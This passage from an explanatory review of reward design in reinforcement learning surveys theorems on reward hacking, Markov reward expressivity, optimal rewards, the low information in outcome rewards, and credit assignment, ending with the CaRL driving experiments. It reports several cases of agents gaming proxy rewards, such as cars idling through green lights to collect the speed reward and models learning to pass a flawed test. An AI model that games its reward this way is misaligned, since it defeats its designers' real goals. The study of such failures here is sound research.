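A single-outcome reward can avoid the problem in the omission theorem, because the theorem concerns what affects the reward, regardless of how many terms the formula has. Suppose the restaurant's system gets +1 if a diner books again and 0 otherwise, and the chance of another booking is the true utility divided by 10. The four splits in the table then lead to another booking 60%, 57%, 49% and 35% of the time. The system gets the highest expected reward by choosing the even split, although its reward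 has one term, is given once and doesn't explicitly include any of the three attributes.

The exception holds only as far as the outcome reflects everything that matters. If diners cannot see how clean the kitchen is, their bookings depend on cooking and service alone, and the system returns to the 6, 6, 0 split. The parcel robot's +1 for an undamaged delivery has the same weakness, because cutting across flower beds saves time and does not affect the reward. A customer's decision to use the service again would probably reflect the flower beds, the delay and the state of the vase, but only as far as the customer noticed them.

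A pass mark can also set a minimum for several attributes at once. If an inspector passes the restaurant only when each activity gets at least 3 units, every split that passes has a utility of at least 5.91. If the minimum is 1 unit, a split of 10, 1 and 1 passes with a utility of 5.16. Someone has to choose the pass mark, and a poor choice can reduce utility as much as a poor weight can.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to handle an incomplete reward. If the robot can hold everything outside the reward constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a true gain, though they acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the reward, which helps if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

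Using both methods together can reach the best possible state. Suppose the restaurant starts with 10 for cooking, 1 for service and 1 for cleaning, a utility of 5.16. The manager first rewards only cooking and service and holds cleaning fixed, which gives 5.5, 5.5, 1 and a utility of 5.69. She then rewards cooking and cleaning and holds service fixed, which raises utility to 5.95. Balancing service against cleaning raises it to 5.99. No reward in this sequence covers more than two attributes, but at each stage the manager has to know which attribute would raise utility the most with an extra unit and which would raise it the least.

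### When a simpler reward is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for a stronger guarantee, that no increase in the proxy at any stage of training can make the true result worse. They compare two rewards over a chosen set of policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

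J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under either reward does not make the pair hackable.

Their example is a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Each room has a true value and a proxy value.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
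|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms reverses the order |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score above the kitchen alone, which is worth more |

As a rough rule, a designer can ignore details if all of them together matter no more than any single thing the reward still includes. Even then, the robot may leave something undone. For example, with proxy values of 1, 1 and 0, it can skip the kitchen and still get the highest score.

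Skalse and colleagues reserve "simplification" for a narrower case, in which the proxy turns some differences into ties but never creates a difference where the true values are equal. If three rooms have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives every room a value of 1 is a simplification. The proxy 1, 1, 0 is not a simplification of the true values 1, 1, 1, because it gives the kitchen a lower value than two rooms that are worth just as much.

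These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Suppose the true values are again 1, 1, 1 and the proxy values are 1, 1, 0. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, averages 0.5 under both. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 0. The second robot does better than the first under the true values but worse under the proxy, so the pair is now hackable.

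Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. It is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

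The argument is simplest for a system that can choose at random between whole policies at the start. If two non-constant rewards form an unhackable pair, they must share a best policy and a worst one. Mixing those two policies in different proportions gives every value in between. Suppose another policy is worth as much as a mix with 40% of the best policy under the proxy, but as much as a mix with 60% under the true reward. A 50% mix then scores above that policy under the proxy and below it under the true reward, so the pair is hackable. For the pair to be unhackable, each policy must equal the same mix in value under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues use a longer proof for policies that make a fresh random choice in each state.

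The result still holds if the set contains only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. If the set is instead finite and at least two of its policies behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but there may not be a useful simplification.

According to the paper, replacing a smoothly graded true reward with a pass-or-fail reward, which is high in one region and low elsewhere, also creates a hackable pair. Suppose a parcel is worth 1 after one minute, 0.1 just before a five-minute deadline and 0 afterwards, and the robot's reward is +1 for meeting the deadline. A robot that always arrives with a second to spare earns 1 but delivers a value of 0.1. A robot that arrives after one minute half the time, and late otherwise, earns 0.5 on average and delivers an average value of 0.5. Training on the deadline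 alone favours the first robot, even though it delivers less value.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". A proxy fails it if any reversal exists, even one that training may never come across. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a very high true value, which are seldom a concern. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. The condition becomes achievable for very small sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one under that reward and a reference policy.

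The theorem gives no reason to prefer either one term or six, because the robot's +1 and almost any weighted sum are both hackable when measured against everything the designer values. It does show that a reward for a narrow task isn't safe just because the task is narrow. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before using it.

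### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

A designer may know exactly which behaviour is acceptable and still have no reward that describes it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for Markov rewards, which can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The paper considers three ways to specify what a designer wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. In each case, some specifications have no matching Markov reward.

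One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes all four score higher than every other policy. To see why, suppose the parcel robot's street has two blocks and its state records only which block it is on. The designer wants it to use the same pavement on both blocks but does not mind which. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for using the left and right pavements on the first block, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second.

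- The acceptable trips earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂.
- The unacceptable trips earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂.

The two acceptable trips have the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers are chosen, so the acceptable trips cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Adding more Markov terms doesn't help, because their sum is itself a Markov reward.

Two changes solve the problem. The designer can add to the state a record of which pavement the robot used on the first block. Or someone can watch the whole trip and give a single reward at the end if the robot stayed on one side. The theorem doesn't cover that reward, because it depends on the history. This is a point in favour of rewards that come once at the end, provided that whoever gives them has a record of the trip. But Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on history are a reasonable target for learning in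 general, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare, at least in small problems. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some of the sets had no matching Markov reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

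Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and of the acceptable behaviour, so it is little use to a designer who hopes that the system will discover a good policy. They compared a reward built by the algorithm with the usual sparse reward in a standard test grid, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The sparse reward is +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a fire. For the comparison, they chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and had the algorithm build a reward for them. Agents learned an acceptable policy quickly from that reward. With the sparse reward they learned more slowly and never quite matched either policy, because an agent can maximise that reward with less caution.

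Another theorem shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. This may partly explain why people in the study by Ratner and colleagues did better when they tuned weights for each environment separately. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. It derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express each kind.

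### The best reward for a learner with limited time

The theorems so far compare policies without considering whether a learner will ever find them. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) takes the learner into account. It separates the reward that drives learning from a fitness function, which scores the learner's whole life. For a given learner and range of environments, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness. By this definition, the optimal reward doesn't have to resemble the fitness function.

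They tested the idea on an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty, the task that Booth and colleagues later gave to experts. Here an agent lived for 75,000 steps, and its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards and found that the best one was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

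Drinking doesn't directly increase fitness, but this reward gives a hungry agent 0.04 more when it is not thirsty. The agent therefore has a reason to drink before it learns that drinking makes eating possible. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, but only penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 helped. Under some other rewards, agents were thirsty far less often but ate too little.

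The simplest version of the designer's objective, a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Subtracting a constant from that reward would leave its best policies unchanged, yet fitness-based rewards that could go below zero did better. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because their agent's value estimates start close to zero, so a negative reward makes whatever it has just tried look worse than the alternatives and pushes it to explore. Two rewards with the same best policies can therefore produce very different behaviour within a limited lifetime.

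In another experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only during the second half. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a slightly higher value when a box was half open, even if the agent was still hungry. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat. When the food arrived, they could eat it at once, whereas agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point.

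Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, treat the choice of reward as an optimisation problem that a program can work on while the agent learns. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe the benefit of designing the reward as making up for a learner's limited computing resources. In both approaches, the designer still needs an objective for judging the results. A single outcome can serve as that objective even when it is a poor signal to learn from.

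Booth and colleagues compared algorithms and discount factors and showed that the optimal reward also depends on the learner, so it gives no general rule for designing rewards. Singh and colleagues found their best reward by testing thousands of candidates in simulation against a fitness function they already knew. A designer who adds a thirst penalty by hand does so without such a search, and in this task only a narrow range of penalties was useful. A potential-based hint is less risky because a poor choice of Φ can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

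## What proofs show about learning from the final outcome alone

An outcome reward can rank every policy correctly and still be useless to a learner. The learner has to reach the outcome at least once, identify which of its choices produced it, and wait for the result to arrive. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, ten thousand delivery robots driving at once will reach a rare success sooner than one would, but they still have to wait just as long for a customer to open the parcel.

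### Finding a success

Suppose the parcel robot passes 20 junctions on its way to the door. At each junction, one of two turns is correct, and the robot gets +1 only if it makes all 20 correct turns. A robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million trips. At five minutes a trip, it would drive for about ten years on average before its first reward.

Feedback along the way would remove almost all of this difficulty. If each trip ended at the first wrong turn and the robot could tell how far it had got, it would need at most 20 failed trips, because each failure would reveal the right turn at one more junction. A potential that rises with each correct turn would give the same help without changing which policy is best. But designers would have to know the correct turns to write that potential, and they choose outcome rewards partly to avoid needing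 that knowledge.

The LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper: does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* uses the same calculation to argue for the power of reinforcement learning. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right half the time, it would need about a million attempts to succeed once, which is impractical, but a trained model might do the task reliably. However, if the only reward is for completing all 20 steps, the model has to find that same one-in-a-million success during training. The argument works better if the model starts on shorter versions of the task, since it would complete a two-step version a quarter of the time.

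Like the puzzle-solving video models, language models often learn from outcome rewards by comparing several attempts at one problem after a verifier has marked each one right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*.

If such a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance that all 16 attempts at a question fail is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, and the model then learns nothing from that question. Only about five of the 32 questions would contribute to an update. Most of those five would have exactly one success, so the update would depend heavily on a few attempts that may have been lucky.

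Information theory gives another way to measure the shortage. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a success rate of 1%, a pass/fail outcome carries about 0.08 bits, because the learner could already have guessed the result. In *Bits per Sample*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares this with showing the model the correct answer, which carries −log₂ p bits at success rate p, or 6.6 bits at 1%. In his example, a model has to complete "The sky is". If it is shown the right answer, it learns "blue" at once, but if it is told only that "halcyon" is wrong, it still has about 100,000 other words to try.

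The next table applies these sums to the 20-junction task, assuming that the robot is equally good at every junction.

| Chance of each correct turn | Chance of all 20 | Groups of 16 with no success | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 99.998% | 0.00002 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 99% | 0.009 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 83% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 12% | 13% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 36% | Under 0.1% | 0.94 |

Improving from 80% to 90% at each junction makes complete successes ten times as common. Below that range, the outcome reward barely helps the learner improve. Patel assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, as scaling trends in language models suggest. On that assumption, a learner starting from nothing spends most of its training in the range where results provide the least information. He recommends keeping the success rate near 50%, for example by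 making tasks harder as the model improves or having a game-playing system play copies of itself.

### Information per hour on long tasks

The longer an attempt, the less information a single final reward provides per token (a word or piece of a word). The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model predicts the next token of existing text and then sees the correct one. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits later, when the model can guess most tokens. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model may write 10,000 tokens and receive at most one bit. Ord guesses that the leading models of 2025 needed about a million tokens per attempt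 on tasks that take a person an hour or two.

Suppose a machine processes 1,000 tokens a second. In an hour, a model can get about 11 million bits of information from pretraining. From reinforcement learning, it can get at most 360 bits if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, or 3.6 bits if each is a million tokens long. At a success rate of 1%, these limits fall to about 29 and 0.3 bits. Ord estimates the overall loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and expects it to grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

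Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less from either kind of training. Scoring partial success could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though he doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from a finer score. He also accepts that some bits are more valuable than others, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can still produce great skill in the tasks it covers, but that the shortage of information keeps the model's skills from extending far beyond them.

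*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies to both Ord and Patel. It accepts their arithmetic but argues that the few bits reinforcement learning provides are more useful because they all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to it. The main evidence is a comparison with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation provides a signal at every token, so it should do much better if only the number of bits mattered, but according to the essay it does worse than reinforcement learning in practice. The essay is speculative by its own description and gives no data for this comparison.

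The essay also assumes, in a footnote, that the reward is perfectly specified. If the outcome is judged by a flawed test, the model learns to pass that test just as efficiently from the same few bits.

Thinking Machines trained a language model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run could supply at most 320,000 bits, which is little enough to fit in a small add-on to the model. Training an add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers worked as well as retraining the entire model, which has about 8 billion. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training supplied at most 5.3 million bits. These results fit Ord's estimate of how little information a run provides, but they also suggest that so little information can produce a large improvement.

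Ord's later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, connects the argument to measured progress. He estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more computing for reinforcement learning, which he notes is consistent with how little information reinforcement learning provides. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's reasoning also has a gap, because if every bit of information takes 10,000 times more computing, each level of skill takes 10,000 times more computing to reach, but the returns to further computing need not diminish any faster. For that to happen, information would have to become scarcer during training, as it would if the model's attempts kept getting longer.

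### Working out which steps earned the reward

Once a learner has some successes and failures, it still has to work out which actions led to them, which is called the credit assignment problem. Several recent proofs show that one number for a whole trip is often only modestly less useful than a number for every step, and identify cases where the difference is enormous.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't make new ones. Each record lists the states and actions in order. Under process supervision, it also includes the reward at every step, while under outcome supervision it includes only the total reward.

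Their method is to find step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. Suppose the robot's route has two stretches, and on each it can take the road or the footpath. The records give only total times:

- Road then road: 70 seconds.
- Road then path: 60 seconds.
- Path then road: 65 seconds.

The path therefore saves 5 seconds on the first stretch and 10 on the second. Taking the path on both stretches should take 55 seconds, which makes this the best route even though the robot has never tried it. Real records contain noise, so Jia and colleagues choose the step rewards that fit the totals with the smallest squared error. They then use these rewards in any algorithm that requires a reward at every step.

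The guarantee depends on coverage, which measures how well the records represent the behaviour the learner is considering. In random trips past 20 junctions, the robot takes the correct turn at any given junction half the time. A perfect policy takes it every time, so the ratio between the two is 2. The ratio for the complete sequence of 20 correct turns is about a million. Earlier reasoning suggested that learning from totals would require good coverage of complete sequences. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of individual states and actions is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, their error in estimating a policy's value is at most a constant times

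H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, C is the coverage ratio for single steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and n is the number of records. Halving the error requires four times as many records. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many for the same error, if C stays the same. Outcome and process supervision are called equivalent up to polynomial factors in the horizon because the number of extra records needed to learn from totals alone grows like a power of H rather than like 2 to the power H.

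Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner with good coverage needs about H⁴/ε² recorded attempts at an H-step task to come within ε of the best policy's return if it sees only each attempt's total reward. The corresponding lower limit for a learner that sees the reward at each step is about H³/ε². Seeing only totals therefore multiplies the data needed by H, so a 100-step task takes roughly 100 times as many attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can avoid this factor in general. It appears even in a task with two actions per step and no uncertainty about what happens next, so it comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number. These exponents aren't directly comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, who scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie scale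 each step's reward that way.

In online learning, the learner collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs a number of attempts proportional to CH³/ε², where C now measures how well the best possible collection of attempts could cover the task. The learner has to estimate the rewards and decide where to explore at the same time. If it first fits reward estimates to the totals it has seen and then uses them to decide where to explore, it can get stuck in a region where it never discovers that the estimates are wrong.

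Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which learning is exponentially harder when the learner sees only the total reward. The learner knows in advance what each action leads to, and the reward depends on d unknown numbers through a simple formula. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² attempts, while one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

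These results don't conflict, because they make different assumptions. The offline learner already has records that cover the important choices, and Ren and Xie's extra factor of H is one of the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow for. The online algorithm is efficient when some modest collection of attempts could cover the task. In the exponential example, a learner that sees step rewards can make up for poor coverage by exploiting the reward's simple formula, but a learner that sees only totals can't. The growth in that example is exponential in the complexity of the reward, and the task has only two steps.

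All of these guarantees assume that the total is a sum of step rewards, but many single outcomes aren't sums. For example, a proof with one false step fails, however good the other steps are. Ren and Xie show that if an attempt scores 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, an offline learner may need a number of records that grows like 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even when single-step coverage is good. For 20 steps, their bound means the learner needs at least 262,144 records to guarantee an average shortfall below one eighth.

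The equivalence therefore supports sparse rewards less than it might seem to. The proofs compare a learner that sees every step's reward with one that sees only the total. If the reward is +1 on delivery and 0 at all other steps, both learners receive the same information, so the equivalence holds but doesn't make the task easier to learn. In the 20-junction task, the state could record whether the robot has already made a wrong turn. The outcome is then a sum of step rewards, but coverage is very poor because only one random trip in a million reaches the rewarded state. Without that record, single-step coverage is good but the outcome is no longer a sum of step rewards, and in both cases the robot still has to find a success.

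In practice, process supervision usually adds new information, such as a person's judgement of each step in a solution. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same point. If a policy delivers the parcel on 30% of trips from a junction, and on 50% of trips after turning left there, turning left has an advantage of 0.2. When each action always has the same result from a given point and there is no discounting, advantages have the same form as the potential-based bonuses that Ng and colleagues proved harmless.

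Using the 50% chance of delivery as the step reward can lead to a worse policy, because a robot could collect 0.5 repeatedly by waiting at a promising junction. If the reward is the advantage instead, the robot gets zero for waiting when that doesn't affect the chance of delivery. But estimating advantages requires some successes, because every advantage is zero if the policy never delivers the parcel from anywhere.

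### Why some sparse tasks are easy

The 20-junction task is unusually hard because one mistake ruins the trip. An easier task is a straight street 20 paces long, with the door at one end and a canal at the other. The trip ends when the robot reaches either, and only the door gives a reward. The robot starts one pace from the canal, and each step is equally likely to go either way. A standard result for random walks gives it a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the door first. If it instead had to choose correctly at 19 two-way junctions in a row, its chance would be 1 in 524,288.

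Both tasks need at least 19 correct moves and give a single reward, at the end. The street is easier because the robot can usually undo a wrong step with a right one. It can also learn which way to go from random trips. From the middle of the street, it reaches the door on 55% of random trips that begin with a step towards the door and 45% of those that begin with a step away, so a few hundred trips of each kind would reveal the better direction.

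Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turn this observation into a measure of difficulty. Imagine a learner that tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each sequence with m random continuations, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions to choose from, each decision needs A^k × m trials, which equals A to the power

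k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest value of this exponent that lets the learner choose correctly at every decision. On the street, looking one step ahead with 400 random continuations is usually enough, so the effective horizon is about 10 and each decision takes about 800 trials. In the 20-junction task, the effective horizon is about 20 and the first decision takes about a million trials.

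The researchers assembled 155 deterministic environments, mostly from video games and small grid worlds, for which they could calculate the best policies. Common algorithms tended to succeed when the action that did best under random play was also the best action overall, and tended to fail when it wasn't. The effective horizon predicted their performance better than earlier theoretical measures did. Among equally sparse tasks, the easier ones tend to be those where unskilled play earns the reward more often after a good move than after a bad one.

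### Waiting for the result

Suppose the delivery company rewards the robot if a customer is still using the service 90 days later. If the company waits for these results before each revision, it can revise the policy about four times a year. Running 10,000 robots in parallel would give 10,000 results per round and a precise estimate of how well the current policy works, but it wouldn't allow more revisions.

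DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 sequential updates, which would take more than 2,500 years at 90 days each. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that language models can often make strong gains in as few as ten updates, but even those would take two and a half years. Ord quotes the technology writer Steve Newman on month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make ..."

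The company could revise the policy every day using the results that arrived that morning, but each result would come from a policy 90 revisions old. Older game-playing systems learned well from stored experience of this kind, but according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reinforcement learning on language models becomes unstable or stops improving when the data is even moderately out of date. The company also wouldn't discover any sooner that a particular revision was a mistake.

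Old records are more useful. A company with five years of deliveries and customer histories can apply the offline methods at once, because the outcomes are already known. But those records only support conclusions about choices that past robots made often enough, so they can't show how customers would respond to a kind of delivery nobody has tried.

Another option is to predict the 90-day result early and reward the prediction. A person who approves or rejects the delivery on the day is making such a prediction. This shortens the wait, but the robot then learns to get favorable predictions rather than good 90-day results. Patel observes that people don't learn mainly from final results. An entrepreneur whose company fails after several years has learned far more from events along the way than from the single bit of information that it failed. He is unsure what the equivalent would be in machine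 learning. A system that could learn how customers behave from its observations during the 90 days would still have to wait for its reward, but it could start learning before then.

Discounting causes a separate problem with distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 1,000 steps has a present value of

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A robot would give up the distant reward for an immediate bonus of 0.0001, and small errors in estimating the value of an action can hide that reward completely. The reward is worth 0.37 with γ = 0.999 and 0.90 with γ = 0.9999. But 90 days is almost 8 million seconds, so for a robot that makes one decision per second, even γ = 0.9999 reduces the reward to practically nothing. If a designer raises the discount factor further or removes discounting from tasks that end, the robot will give the distant reward its proper weight, but the result will take just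 as long to arrive.

### What a pretrained model changes

The most pessimistic calculations assume a learner that starts by acting at random, but a pretrained language model has already learned from many worked solutions, programs and explanations. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, it completes the task on 36% of attempts, and almost every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures.

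Coverage also improves, because the model produces the full correct sequence in about one in three of its own attempts. The coverage ratio for complete sequences therefore falls from about a million to 2.8. The effective horizon also shrinks if the model's attempts replace the random continuations, since the model can often recover from an awkward first step. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* similarly explains that an older system that learned Atari games from nothing had to get all its knowledge of the game from the reward, while a language model needs only a small, targeted adjustment.

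Because so much depends on the starting success rate, it makes sense to measure it first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses two lightweight checks before training a medical system to ask for information. One calculates whether an ideal questioner would do much better than a system that decides immediately. The other tests whether the untrained system ever produces the kind of questioning that the reward should strengthen. Passing both checks doesn't guarantee success, but if either fails, reinforcement learning is unlikely to help.

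A model can have a high success rate without succeeding in the right way. Patel worries that a model will often solve a training problem by matching it to a familiar pattern and only rarely by thinking about the best approach. A pass-or-fail reward gives both kinds of success the same score. Training strengthens whichever method appears more often among the successes, so pattern matching can become dominant before the model has produced enough examples of the more general method. He suggests this may be why models that excel in programming contests still leave obvious faults in larger projects. Experiments are needed to determine how much training on outcomes adds new abilities and how much it selects among existing ones.

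When a model almost never succeeds at a task, developers often train it on examples of similar work before applying the outcome reward. This pretraining may reduce the number of rounds needed, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a 90-day result. It also gives the designer another way to influence the method, because the model becomes more likely to try the methods shown in the examples. The outcome reward allows any method in principle, but in practice the model chooses mostly among those that its earlier training made likely.

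## Experiments in driving, robotics and games

Proofs can show which policy a reward ranks highest, but training runs are needed to find out which policy a learner reaches. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a direct test in driving. In *CaRL*, they replaced a popular many-term reward with one built around a single quantity. Their reward did worse than the old one at the usual training settings, but far better than it after they changed one setting.

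### Rewarding a car for progress

The experiments use CARLA, the simulator whose published reward gives a crash a higher score than staying parked. The test has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards, such as another car running a red light. The simulator gives the car the true positions of everything around it, so the test measures decisions rather than perception. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, so a perfect trip scores 100.

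The older reward, from a 2021 system called Roach, adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and orientation, which are set by hand-written driving rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. After about two million steps of training, some cars had learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the fully trained cars still slowed down as they approached a green light.

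CaRL's reward for one time step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 unless the car is breaking a soft rule such as the speed limit. Breaking a hard rule, for example by hitting something, ends the trip. T is 1 if the trip ends with the car hitting something or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

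Jaeger and colleagues state three principles behind this design:

- The total reward is finite. A route contains only 100 points, so a car gains nothing by waiting at a light.
- The reward specifies what to do and not how to do it, so no rule-based planner supplies targets.
- The behaviour that earns the most reward also earns the highest possible score on the benchmark's metric.

They trained policies on both rewards with PPO, a standard algorithm that collects a batch of experience, then adjusts the policy in small steps. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded time steps averaged for each adjustment. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of driving scores over five training runs.

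| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the Roach cars stood still on many routes. A stationary car that is in the right place and facing the right way still earns the position and orientation rewards and loses only on speed. By the end of training, these cars had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more data smooths the adjustments and makes training more likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

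The Roach score of 2 may partly reflect unfinished training, which the experiment doesn't rule out. If each run used the standard 10 million time steps, the larger mini-batch left room for about 39,000 adjustments instead of 156,000, and cars that were only starting to accelerate may have needed more. CaRL had the same limit and still improved, so its advantage at this setting is real.

Larger mini-batches allow many simulators to run in parallel, which makes far longer training practical. With 300 million time steps, CaRL's score rose from 31 to 64, but the mini-batch also grew from 1,024 to 16,384, so the gain can't be credited to the extra data alone. (The baseline is 31 rather than 38 because the researchers had given the car a wider but coarser view, which hurts when data is scarce.) The researchers report no Roach run at this scale. CaRL's 42-point lead is over a version of Roach that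 scored 22 with its original settings and 10 million steps. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, scored higher than CaRL at 73, though it has advance information about which hazard is coming.

### The choices that remain in CaRL's reward

This experiment supports the claim that a bounded reward for progress can beat a reward for matching a rule-based planner. It doesn't test a reward given only at the destination, because CaRL's reward is dense.

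The reward also keeps much of the structure of a many-term reward function, with six events that end the trip and five soft rules that scale the reward. One of the soft rules describes behaviour directly, through a factor that falls from 1 at the centre of the lane to 0 on the lane marking. Jaeger and colleagues included it because cars trained without it could drive but ignored lanes.

Multiplying by factors removes the explicit weights but not the trade-offs. A near miss, defined as a predicted collision within one second, halves the car's reward for the next 500 time steps, or 50 seconds. If a car on a one-kilometre route drives at CaRL's average of 16.4 km/h and breaks no other rule, it earns about 0.046 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, all its future progress is worth about 4.6 points. A collision forfeits that and subtracts 1 more point, for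 a total loss of 5.6, while a near miss loses the car about 2.3. A collision therefore reduces the discounted reward roughly two and a half times as much as a near miss. This ratio is not written in the formula and would change with the discount factor.

CaRL's reward also fails the comparison that Knox and colleagues applied to older driving rewards, because a car that crashes halfway scores higher than one that stays parked, with about 49 points before discounting against none. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty T small so that an untrained car still sets off.

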